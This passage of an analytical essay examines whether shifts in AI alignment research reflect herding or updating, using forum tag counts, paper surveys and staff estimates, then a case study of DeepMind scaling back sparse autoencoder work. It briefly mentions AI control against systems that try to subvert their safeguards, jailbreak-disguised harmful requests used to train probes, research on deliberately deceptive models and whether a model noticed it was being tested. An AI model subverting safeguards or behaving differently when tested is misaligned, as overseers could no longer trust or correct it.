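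The team member suggested several causes. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and he later posted a long list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time as the announcement. Recruitment programmes such as MATS had also begun to produce new full-time researchers. One commenter reported that people at effective altruism conferences were recommending the site for discussions of AI, and another added that people were encouraged to post there to get noticed by employers.

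Monthly counts can't separate these causes, because each would increase the number of AI posts in the same few months. Data on who wrote the extra posts would help.

| Explanation | Who would write the extra posts | What else to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's posts changed minds | People who had been writing on LessWrong about other things | Many of the new posts discuss his arguments |
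| New models drew attention to AI | Both regulars and newcomers | AI posts increase on unrelated sites too |
| Recruitment programmes grew | Newcomers who had taken part in them | Posts increase when each programme runs |
| People wanted to get noticed | People looking for jobs in the field | They post less once they have a job |

Only the first explanation is mainly about people on the site influencing one another, and even that could be updating if they found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing. The second is a common shock, and the third is a composition effect. None of the data would show which alignment agendas gained or lost, because the AI tag covers them all.

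The accuracy of the tags also depends on the people who add them. One reader had hidden everything tagged AI but still saw AI posts, because some had no tag yet and others had only a narrower tag for machine learning. She or he often added the missing tags by hand. A member of the team said that moderators took a few hours to process new posts, and that the team planned to prompt authors to choose a core tag. If that worked, the number of posts tagged AI would rise even if people wrote no more about AI.

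The team also responded to the surge by promoting older posts on rationality, and it planned to show newer ones more prominently. These changes could affect what people wrote next, so comparing topics before and after them partly measures the effect of the site's design. More posts also don't necessarily mean more attention. One commenter wrote that there was now too much AI content to read all of it, so they read almost none.

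### Three counts of one forum

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a separate site for the effective altruism movement, have counted its tags several times. One of them downloaded every post from September 2014 to June 2023 to test the common story that the movement began with global poverty and then abandoned it for the long-term future. He found no clear waves in what people posted about. The share of posts about global health and development rose slowly. Posts tagged "longtermism", the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority, reached half their total number earlier than posts on global health did.

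AI safety did become much more prominent, but only from the second half of 2021. He thought that real-world events such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably contributed a lot to this, but acknowledged that an information cascade would also fit the data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have started the rise, though it may explain why the rise continued.

Another user sorted the tags into broad categories and found that their shares had barely changed from year to year. A third count, limited to 2023, found that AI safety was the most common topic from March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. These results are compatible because yearly totals for broad categories smooth out a rise that monthly totals for one tag show clearly, and a count that ends early misses a late surge. The shares also depend on how topics are grouped. One commenter pointed out that nuclear war could belong under either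 catastrophic risks or long-term risks, and that moving such topics would greatly change the size of both.

The average number of tags per forum post also rose, from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. A topic that received a constant 6.25% of all tags would therefore have appeared on 10% of posts at the beginning (1.6 × 6.25%) and 24% at the end (3.9 × 6.25%), even though interest in it relative to other topics had not grown.

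One label can also replace another. Use of the tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and then gave way to "AI safety". The user who noticed this didn't know why, but the two names mean nearly the same thing, so someone who tracked only "AI risk" would have concluded that people were abandoning a topic that was still growing.

### What counts as a safety paper

Conference papers have fixed dates and named authors, so they avoid some of these problems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers mainly about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The conferences also grew, from 6,946 accepted papers a year to 20,160, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290.

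With growth like this, nearly every early topic will lose share. A safety topic that grew tenfold, from 10 papers in 2020 to 100 in 2025, would still have fallen from 29% of safety papers to 8%. To keep its share, it would have needed about 370 papers in 2025.

Part of the growth may come from how the categories are defined. Silva and Oduro put work on interpreting highly capable systems in their safety category, and work on explaining narrow or already deployed models in a separate reliability category. A group that used the same method on a small image classifier in 2020 and on a large language model in 2025 could therefore move into the safety category without changing its agenda.

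In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences, which they selected using keywords and then a language model. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two camps, so a few people provide most of the contact.

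Most of the concentration in that second figure comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics", the best-connected 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. The study concerns the divide between safety and ethics, not the agendas within alignment, but a similar network could help an observer work out which alignment researchers are likely to influence each other.

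Conference papers miss much of alignment research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest results often appear as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. This method captures many preprints, but the mix of topics then depends on which laboratories and researchers are on the list. If the list includes no agent foundations group, for example, agent foundations will seem a smaller topic than it is.

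*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits companies with 255 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and universities with 438, after dividing the credit for joint papers. Companies account for 37% of these safety papers but only 29% of all the generative AI papers in the comparison. Their safety work is concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, so if companies published less, these topics would seem to decline even if the companies did just as much research on them.

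| Count | Period | How papers got in | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | A language model judged each paper's main focus | Preprints and forum posts |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | Preprints, journals and forum posts |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Up to July 2025 | An earlier collection, plus 35 laboratories and researchers | Forum posts, and preprints from anyone not on the list |
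| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers on generative AI | Safety work on other kinds of AI |

If alignment research is concentrating on fewer topics, it may be following a trend across AI research. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divided AI research into 150 topics and found that their shares became more equal until around 2012 and less equal after that. The turning point coincides with the first big successes of deep neural networks in image recognition, so researchers may have concentrated on fewer topics because a method had started to work. Anyone who finds the same pattern in alignment should first check whether it is stronger there than in AI generally.

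### What headcounts can hide

Publications lag behind people's decisions about what to work on, so data on jobs could in principle reveal a shift earlier. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical AI safety organisations with the equivalent of 629 full-time staff, and puts each organisation in one category. The staff numbers are estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Adding up the staff in each category shows how much some categories depend on a single employer. The figures below include organisations that have since closed.

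| Category | Estimated staff | Largest employer | Its share of the category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) | 33% |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) | 50% |
| Safety of large language models | 87 | OpenAI (15) | 17% |
| Agent foundations | 18 | MIRI (10) | 56% |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (10) | 91% |

If the British government halved its institute's staff, the evaluations workforce would shrink by a quarter even if no researcher had changed their mind about evaluations. The agent foundations figures include a real example: the analysis treats MIRI's technical work as having ended in 2024, which cuts the category from 18 people to 8. Because one employer made that decision, an observer should not count it as ten separate decisions.

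Giving each organisation one category also hides a lot of work. AI control means trying to get useful work out of AI systems safely, even if they are trying to subvert their safeguards. Apart from Redwood's staff, only one person is counted under this heading, although teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute also publish on it. If half of Anthropic's 40 safety researchers moved from interpretability to control, the count for each category would not change.

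The figures for past years are even less informative, because the analyst assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The first version of the analysis, from 2022, had assumed steady growth from one person, and changing this helped raise the estimate for 2016 from under 50 people to over 100. The new estimate for 2015 is about 50 people, but someone who was in the field that year thought there were at most 30. The analysis gives a growth rate of 21% a year, which is probably too low, since assuming constant size inflates the estimates for the early years most.

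A series of annual reviews counts agendas instead of organisations. The latest, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), describes itself as shallow because its writers are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The reviews linked to about 200 papers and posts in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The project's *Methodology* page explains the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would account for only about 60 of the 500 extra links in 2025, so most of the rest presumably came from looking harder.

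The reviewers also change their categories every year. The first review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, judged that the big laboratories were betting heavily on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The 2025 review puts debate, one version of this idea, under the heading "Make AI solve it". A reader who compared only the headings might mistake this change for evidence that scalable oversight had failed.

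Staff estimates in the reviews are often wide ranges, such as 5 to 50 people for AI control in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed 1 to 10 for a small agent foundations group now called Dovetail. The researcher behind the group replied that the actual average over the year was 2. The headcount analysis, which projects current staff backwards, gives 5 for 2024. A group listed at 1 to 10 could lose most of its staff without its entry changing.

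Even so, the reviews contain a rare "graveyard" of agendas that the reviewers know to be inactive. For most agendas without public results, the reviewers checked with the people involved in case they had missed anything. The list would be a useful record of abandoned agendas if it included when and why work on each one stopped.

Data on training programmes and job adverts could show what newcomers are choosing, but they can also mislead. At MATS, for example, a rise in interpretability projects may only mean that more interpretability mentors had places to offer. The topics applicants asked for would be more informative than the ones they got. Job adverts reflect what employers can afford, and a single advert may cover one post or twenty.

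### A falling share when nobody leaves

Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers study a topic. Another 100 researchers then join the field, and 10 of them choose that topic. Its share falls from 40% to 25% (50 of 200), although it has gained ten people and lost none. Two very different events would produce the same fall.

| What happened | Original researchers still on the topic | Newcomers on the topic | New share |
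| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most newcomers chose other topics | 40 | 10 | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| 15 people switched to other topics | 25 | None arrived | 25 of 100, or 25% |
| 20 people on the topic left the field | 20 | None arrived | 20 of 80, or 25% |

The growth rate in the headcount analysis is high enough to produce a fall of this size within a few years. If the field grows by 21% a year and a tenth of newcomers choose the topic, the topic's share falls from 40% to 35% after one year and to 24% after four, even if everyone already working on it stays.

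The observer can distinguish the three cases by following the original 100 people by name. In the first case, 40 of them still work on the topic. In the second, 15 have started publishing on something else, and in the third, 20 have stopped publishing on alignment. The observer needs to compare each person's topics before and after, because if 15 people leave the topic and 15 others from the original group take it up, the total is still 40.

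This shows that the newcomers' choices need explaining, but not why only 10% of them chose a topic that 40% of their predecessors worked on. They may have read the evidence and found it weak, or they may have copied one another or gone where mentors had places. A composition effect rules out herding only among people who were already in the field.

### Following people across venues

Most of the researchers in Kirchner and colleagues' data had published fewer than five articles, so it would often be unclear whether someone had quit or was just between publications. A researcher who publishes once a year on average, at random times, has a 37% chance of publishing nothing in a given year and a 14% chance of publishing nothing for two years. Counting anyone who publishes nothing for two years as having quit would therefore misclassify about one in seven such researchers.

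Researchers with a single paper can't be seen switching. Roytburg and Miller excluded them, 78% of the 20,690 authors, because they made the network too sparse to analyse. That was reasonable for studying established collaborations, but it probably also excluded most newcomers, whom an observer needs to count to measure a composition effect.

Work can also move from forums to papers. Suppose an agenda starts with 30 forum posts and 10 papers a year, and later has 10 posts and 40 papers a year. Forum posts have fallen by two thirds, but total output has risen from 40 to 50. The work may have moved because the agenda matured and began to produce results that conferences would accept. Counting only forum posts would make this growth look like a decline, while counting only papers would exaggerate it.

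Tracking people across forums and papers requires matching usernames to author names. One of the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' data, with 44 articles on alignment foundations, uses the pseudonym "Diffractor". If this person began publishing papers under another name, they would seem to have abandoned the topic while someone new took it up. Joint work can also mislead, since a paper with 60 authors can make them all appear to have the same interest.

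Citations lag behind researchers' decisions, and counting them up to a fixed date gives older papers more time to collect them. In a count that ends in March 2025, papers from early 2020 have had five years and papers from late 2024 only a few months, so recent topics will seem neglected. A fairer comparison would use the citations each paper received in, say, its first 18 months, and leave out younger papers. A topic's total also can't show whether people cite a wide range of its papers or all cite the same few.

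### What a proper test would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of herding against updating on any of these data. The user who counted Effective Altruism Forum tags mentioned a cascade only as a possibility. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Those conditions make herding more plausible, but people also rely on trust when they pass on sound evidence, so the conditions alone can't establish that any particular shift was herding.

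A proper test would follow individual researchers through several shifts. Every three months or so, it would record for each person:

- what she was working on, judged from the work itself instead of from tags
- which claims and methods that work depended on
- what relevant results she knew about, and when she learned of them
- which of her mentors, co-authors and close colleagues had left the agenda, and whether she knew their reasons
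- who employed and funded her, and whether that had changed.

The analysis would then estimate how much a researcher's chance of leaving an agenda rose after a result undermined her own work, and how much it rose after a colleague left without giving a reason. It would also need to include similar agendas with no bad news for comparison, and to keep people who joined or left the field in the records.

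The annual reviews list names under each agenda, so they could be a rough starting point. An observer could sort the entries from 2023 to 2025 into one fixed set of categories and check where each person appears. She would have to treat missing names cautiously, since the reviewers warn that an omission means little. If someone seems to have changed agendas, she could ask when they did so and what they had read beforehand, though their memory would be less reliable than records from the time.

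Small numbers would still be a problem. Suppose 40 people work on an agenda, a test refutes a claim that 20 of them rely on, and 8 of those 20 leave, as do 4 of the other 20. The first group's rate is twice as high, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time. With five agendas of the same size and the same rates, 40 out of 100 would leave compared with 20 out of 100, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. If they copy one another, which is what the comparison is meant to detect, the larger sample provides less evidence than the calculation implies, and the observer would need more agendas, preferably ones that don't share people or employers.

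## Sparse autoencoders: the diagnostics applied to one case

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, a tool many groups had taken up over the previous year and a half. The case suits the diagnostics unusually well because the negative results are dated, the team explained its decision publicly and at length, and several other groups kept working on sparse autoencoders.

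### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

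A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the patterns. It rewrites the list as a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that aren't. If x is the original list and z the longer one, then

z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

where f sets weak values to zero and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts A, a, B and b to minimise

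(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (number of active entries in z)

so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a rougher copy. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the hope is that each will stand for something people recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained typical examples on Gemma-2-2B. These had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

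To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model the passages that activate it most and ask the model what the passages have in common. They can also steer the original model by forcing a feature to a high value, then check whether the model starts writing about that concept. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which concepts to look for, so it might find some that nobody expected. But they also have no list of the model's true concepts to check the features against.

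### Why so many groups took it up

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and a paper from Anthropic the same autumn found interpretable features in small models. In 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI extended it to GPT-4. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained autoencoders, so that others could work on the method without paying to train their own.

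Some researchers hoped that the method would eventually give a complete and accurate catalogue of what a model computes, which they could search for anything dangerous. There was little evidence that it was already useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cited only three papers in which the features had helped with a real task, and each examined a single example. Most other work had measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its input.

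Many early adopters also knew each other. The acknowledgements of the 2023 paper mention the training programme MATS, the funder Open Philanthropy, five members of OpenAI's interpretability team and Arthur Conmy, who later signed DeepMind's announcement. These connections don't show that anyone copied anyone, because a promising new method also attracts people who don't know each other. But researchers rushed into sparse autoencoders before most of the evidence about their usefulness was available, so the rush looks more like herding than the later move away from them does.

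### The negative results before the announcement

Most of the tests compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools, the most important of which is the linear probe. To train one, researchers collect examples with and without some property and fit a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that distinguishes the two groups. This takes little compute, but a probe can only detect properties its users already know to look for. The tests usually score detection by the probability that a method ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

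Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. In one, from October 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons and found that suppressing the relevant features worked less well than existing techniques.

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger test, which compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the existing labels of DeepMind's autoencoders. A language model judged the steered text for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The steering score runs from 0 to 2.

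| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a model in plain words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the averages of examples with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

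The last two rows complicate the result. When Wu and colleagues chose features by their fit to examples instead of by their labels, the autoencoder made up about 90% of its deficit in detection, so the automatic labels caused most of that failure. But choosing features this way did not improve steering, and a simple difference of averages beat the autoencoder there too.

Also in January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues published *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with sparse autoencoders on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, features from the random models got similar interpretability scores to features from the trained ones, so the scores can't show by themselves that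 an autoencoder has found something the model learned. But the scores did not reflect a difference in the deeper layers, where features from the trained models responded to a wider variety of words while those from the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a popular way of judging sparse autoencoders than against the autoencoders themselves.

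Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February 2025 with the broadest comparison, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. They expected autoencoder features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training examples. To imitate a practitioner with several tools, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of data and scored it on another, then repeated the process with autoencoder probes added to the options.

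With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe came out best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. Adding it didn't raise the average when data was scarce or unbalanced either. For tests with wrong labels or unfamiliar examples, the validation set would have been misleading and couldn't reliably be used to choose a method, so the researchers compared the autoencoder probe directly with a standard probe. The standard probe did better on average in both cases.

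They repeated the core tests on a Llama model with autoencoders that another group had trained, so the failure was not limited to Gemma. However, all the main tests used the layer where the standard methods performed best, which may have helped those methods.

### What DeepMind tested and what it announced

Smith and colleagues chose the task of recognising when a user intends harm, which they thought would suit sparse autoencoders. They expected a probe that used a few meaningful features to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data. They trained probes on 4,046 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to trick a model into complying. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources with new jailbreaks.

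The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, while no single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. About 20 features together did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders were also losing relevant information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt numbers instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

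The autoencoders did help improve the score of the linear probe, the method they were being compared with. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which the probe might otherwise have learned.

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, and the work on forgetting. They gave particular weight to the shortage of successes, arguing that if the method were a big step forward, tasks where it beat simple alternatives should not be so hard to find. This argument from silence is reasonable here because many people had been looking.

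They doubted that sparse autoencoders would transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not call the method useless or say that everyone should stop working on it, and they kept it as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. They said they might return to it if they found an important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. Meanwhile, they planned to compare versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and try to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

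They were also unsure what their test had shown. They no longer knew whether even a perfect autoencoder should be expected to beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model.

A commenter pressed this point, arguing that a linear probe is nearly the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled, while an autoencoder can only discard information. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the labelled one, and a faithful autoencoder would find the model's version. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse a request. That would have been a fairer test of whether the features describe the model, but it wouldn't affect the finding that people who want to catch harmful requests should use a probe.

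Another researcher, Sam Marks, had never expected a complete catalogue and thought that a rough understanding could be valuable. For example, autoencoder features might let researchers remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, even without data that separate gender from occupation. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked in his own demonstration, so the task had been easier than he thought. He also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete catalogue should lower their expectations considerably.

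Rajamanoharan replied that sparse autoencoders, like clustering and other techniques for finding patterns without labels, are useful for a first look, but that a method with labelled examples will probably do better once someone has a hypothesis. The two therefore agreed that the most ambitious hope for sparse autoencoders had become less likely to be realised, but they disagreed about how useful the method still was.

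### How many independent findings there were

The announcement relied on four sets of negative results, including the team's own, and three of the four share authors. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the announcement and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which came out of Nanda's mentoring stream at MATS. Conmy co-wrote the announcement and the paper on forgetting.

| Date | Work | Connection to DeepMind's team | Autoencoders tested |
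| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Nanda advised on choosing features | DeepMind's |
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues | No shared authors | Their own |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | Two shared authors | DeepMind's and another group's |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | The team itself | DeepMind's, some with further training |
| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues | No shared authors | Their own |

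If the errors of the three works with shared authors correlate at 0.5, those works count as one and a half independent findings. AxBench, the only one of the four without an author from the team, brings the total to at most two and a half. It is not fully independent of the others, because a fault in DeepMind's autoencoders or their labels would have affected it too.

Heap and colleagues are a separate group and used their own autoencoders, but they tested the scores, not the method's usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds more evidence, though it appeared nearly a year after the announcement. Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.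 The fourth found 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on real models while keeping parts of the autoencoders random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for editing facts in a model, compared with 0.72. However, one nearly random version could still learn a good deal, because each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start. The team had designed a new kind of sparse autoencoder the year before, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

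The same was true at DeepMind, whose tests reflected badly on autoencoders the team had built and released itself. The shared authorship also means that several people who made the decision had seen the evidence first-hand, so they had less need to copy anyone than most researchers in the field.

### Who carried on

Nine months after the announcement, DeepMind's team released a larger set of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Six of the eight people who signed the announcement co-wrote this paper. The project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Even so, Google DeepMind repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on such tools remained a lower priority.

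The team sharply cut its work on improving sparse autoencoders but continued to supply them as a tool. An observer who counted papers would conclude that the team had never left the area, while someone who read only the announcement's headline would think it had left completely.

McDougall and colleagues said they were responding to "a surge of recent work" that used sparse autoencoders to study how models work and to trace circuits, the chains of features that produce a particular answer. Anthropic had led much of this work, using close relatives of sparse autoencoders called transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Rajamanoharan had praised that research in his reply to Marks, particularly because the researchers accepted that people must correct some features by hand.

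Others applied the method elsewhere or tried to rehabilitate it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used it on a model of neural recordings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report the strongest recent result in its favour. They suspected that bad labels had caused much of the failure in AxBench, so they matched features to the tags that users had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model for labels. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the sites, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

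This is good evidence that AxBench underrated the features, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier test, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so LoRA might have too. Prompting still outscored the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen concluded that autoencoders deserved some of their early reputation, although optimism about them had faded.

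Sparse autoencoders were still in use in 2026. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, offers the new DeepMind autoencoders on its *Gemma-3-12B* page, and its menu includes an updated circuit tracer and tests for sparse autoencoders. The menu also lists a newer tool, natural language autoencoders, which may draw some people away from sparse autoencoders even without new evidence against them.

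None of this shows how many researchers left. A count of papers that mention sparse autoencoders would be a poor measure, because it would treat Korznikov and colleagues' criticism, Jørgensen and Hansen's defence and DeepMind's new release all as activity. The method's share of the field would also mislead, because newcomers alone could have shrunk it. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

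### DeepMind's own decision

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| Sign | Ratio | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team cut back after its own test failed | 3 | It already had doubts and wanted grounds for leaving |
| Most of the field was still investing in the method | 4 | Close colleagues had privately lost hope |
| It published detailed reasons, including facts that weakened its case | 2 | The team writes carefully whatever its motives |
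| It kept the uses that its tests had not undermined | 2 | Other researchers wanted the tools |
| The shape of the decline, and counts of papers | About 1 | Anything |

The test deserves only a 3 because the team had doubts before it began. Smith and colleagues explained that they ran the project because nobody could tell how well sparse autoencoders worked. Still, they picked a task where they expected the method to do well, and they retrained the autoencoders when the first results were disappointing. A team looking for an excuse to drop the method would have had little reason to do either. Reverse causation is also unlikely, since enthusiasm was still high when the tests began.

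The best evidence against herding is that DeepMind appeared to move first, but this doesn't rule herding out, because doubts were already circulating among people who knew each other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had discussed the method's flaws in January 2025, and DeepMind's announcement refers readers to its list. Its authors included Nanda and Conmy, along with researchers from Anthropic and MIT. If these researchers had lost confidence together in private conversations, outsiders would still have seen DeepMind move first.

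Multiplying the ratios gives 48, which is too high because the signs aren't independent. For example, a team that runs its own test will also find it easier to publish detailed reasons. Ten to one is a more sensible estimate. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 91% that the team was updating rather than herding.

That figure leaves out other explanations, two of which remain plausible. One is that better opportunities drew the team away, which could have happened even if the tests had gone moderately well. New models that reason at length had recently appeared, and the team named them among its next subjects. Their arrival would be a common shock, and it probably affected the timing.

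The team was also changing how it judged research in general. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift over the previous year away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, and advises researchers to try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods for studying whether Claude Sonnet noticed that it was being tested. Sparse autoencoders had clearly done badly by the standard of immediate usefulness, but the tests were less decisive by the older standard of finding a model's true concepts. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new standard, arguing that nobody could have foreseen how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would be useful.

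A change of standard based on arguments still counts as evidence-driven updating under the definition used here. But it means another team could accept every number in the announcement and reasonably keep working on sparse autoencoders.

### The people who read the announcement

The verdict on DeepMind doesn't apply to people who read its announcement. The announcement contained both the data and the news that a prominent team was moving on. Readers who responded to either would have left after March 2025, so the timing is about equally likely under both explanations, a ratio of about 1. A LessWrong moderator also promoted the post, partly because it seemed well calibrated, so many people would have seen it within a short time. If departures clustered in the following months, that would be little evidence of why people left.

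Sparse autoencoders had performed poorly in tests of detecting known concepts and steering, but their features had hardly been tested for tracing circuits. If researchers were responding to this evidence, later work on detection and steering should have declined more than work on circuits. The surge that McDougall and colleagues describe fits this prediction. It favours updating by perhaps 1.5 to 1 over the rival explanation that researchers had stopped following DeepMind's lead and begun following Anthropic's.

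The published reactions were not herding either. Korznikov and colleagues cited the announcement and AxBench, then ran their own experiments. Jørgensen and Hansen challenged AxBench with a new test. But people who write papers about a method are the least likely to have dropped it without looking at the evidence. Anyone who switched topics after seeing the headline would have left no such record, and a student who had never started on sparse autoencoders would not even be counted as having left.

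So the evidence that DeepMind's team updated is fairly strong, but its readers are still about as likely to have herded as to have updated. It isn't clear that many of them stopped working on sparse autoencoders. To find out, an observer could list everyone who published on them in 2024, separate those who used them for detection or steering from those who traced circuits, and check what each person was working on a year after the announcement. If both groups had left the topic at the same rate, and former MATS participants had left faster than people with no connection to Nanda's team, herding would become the better explanation.
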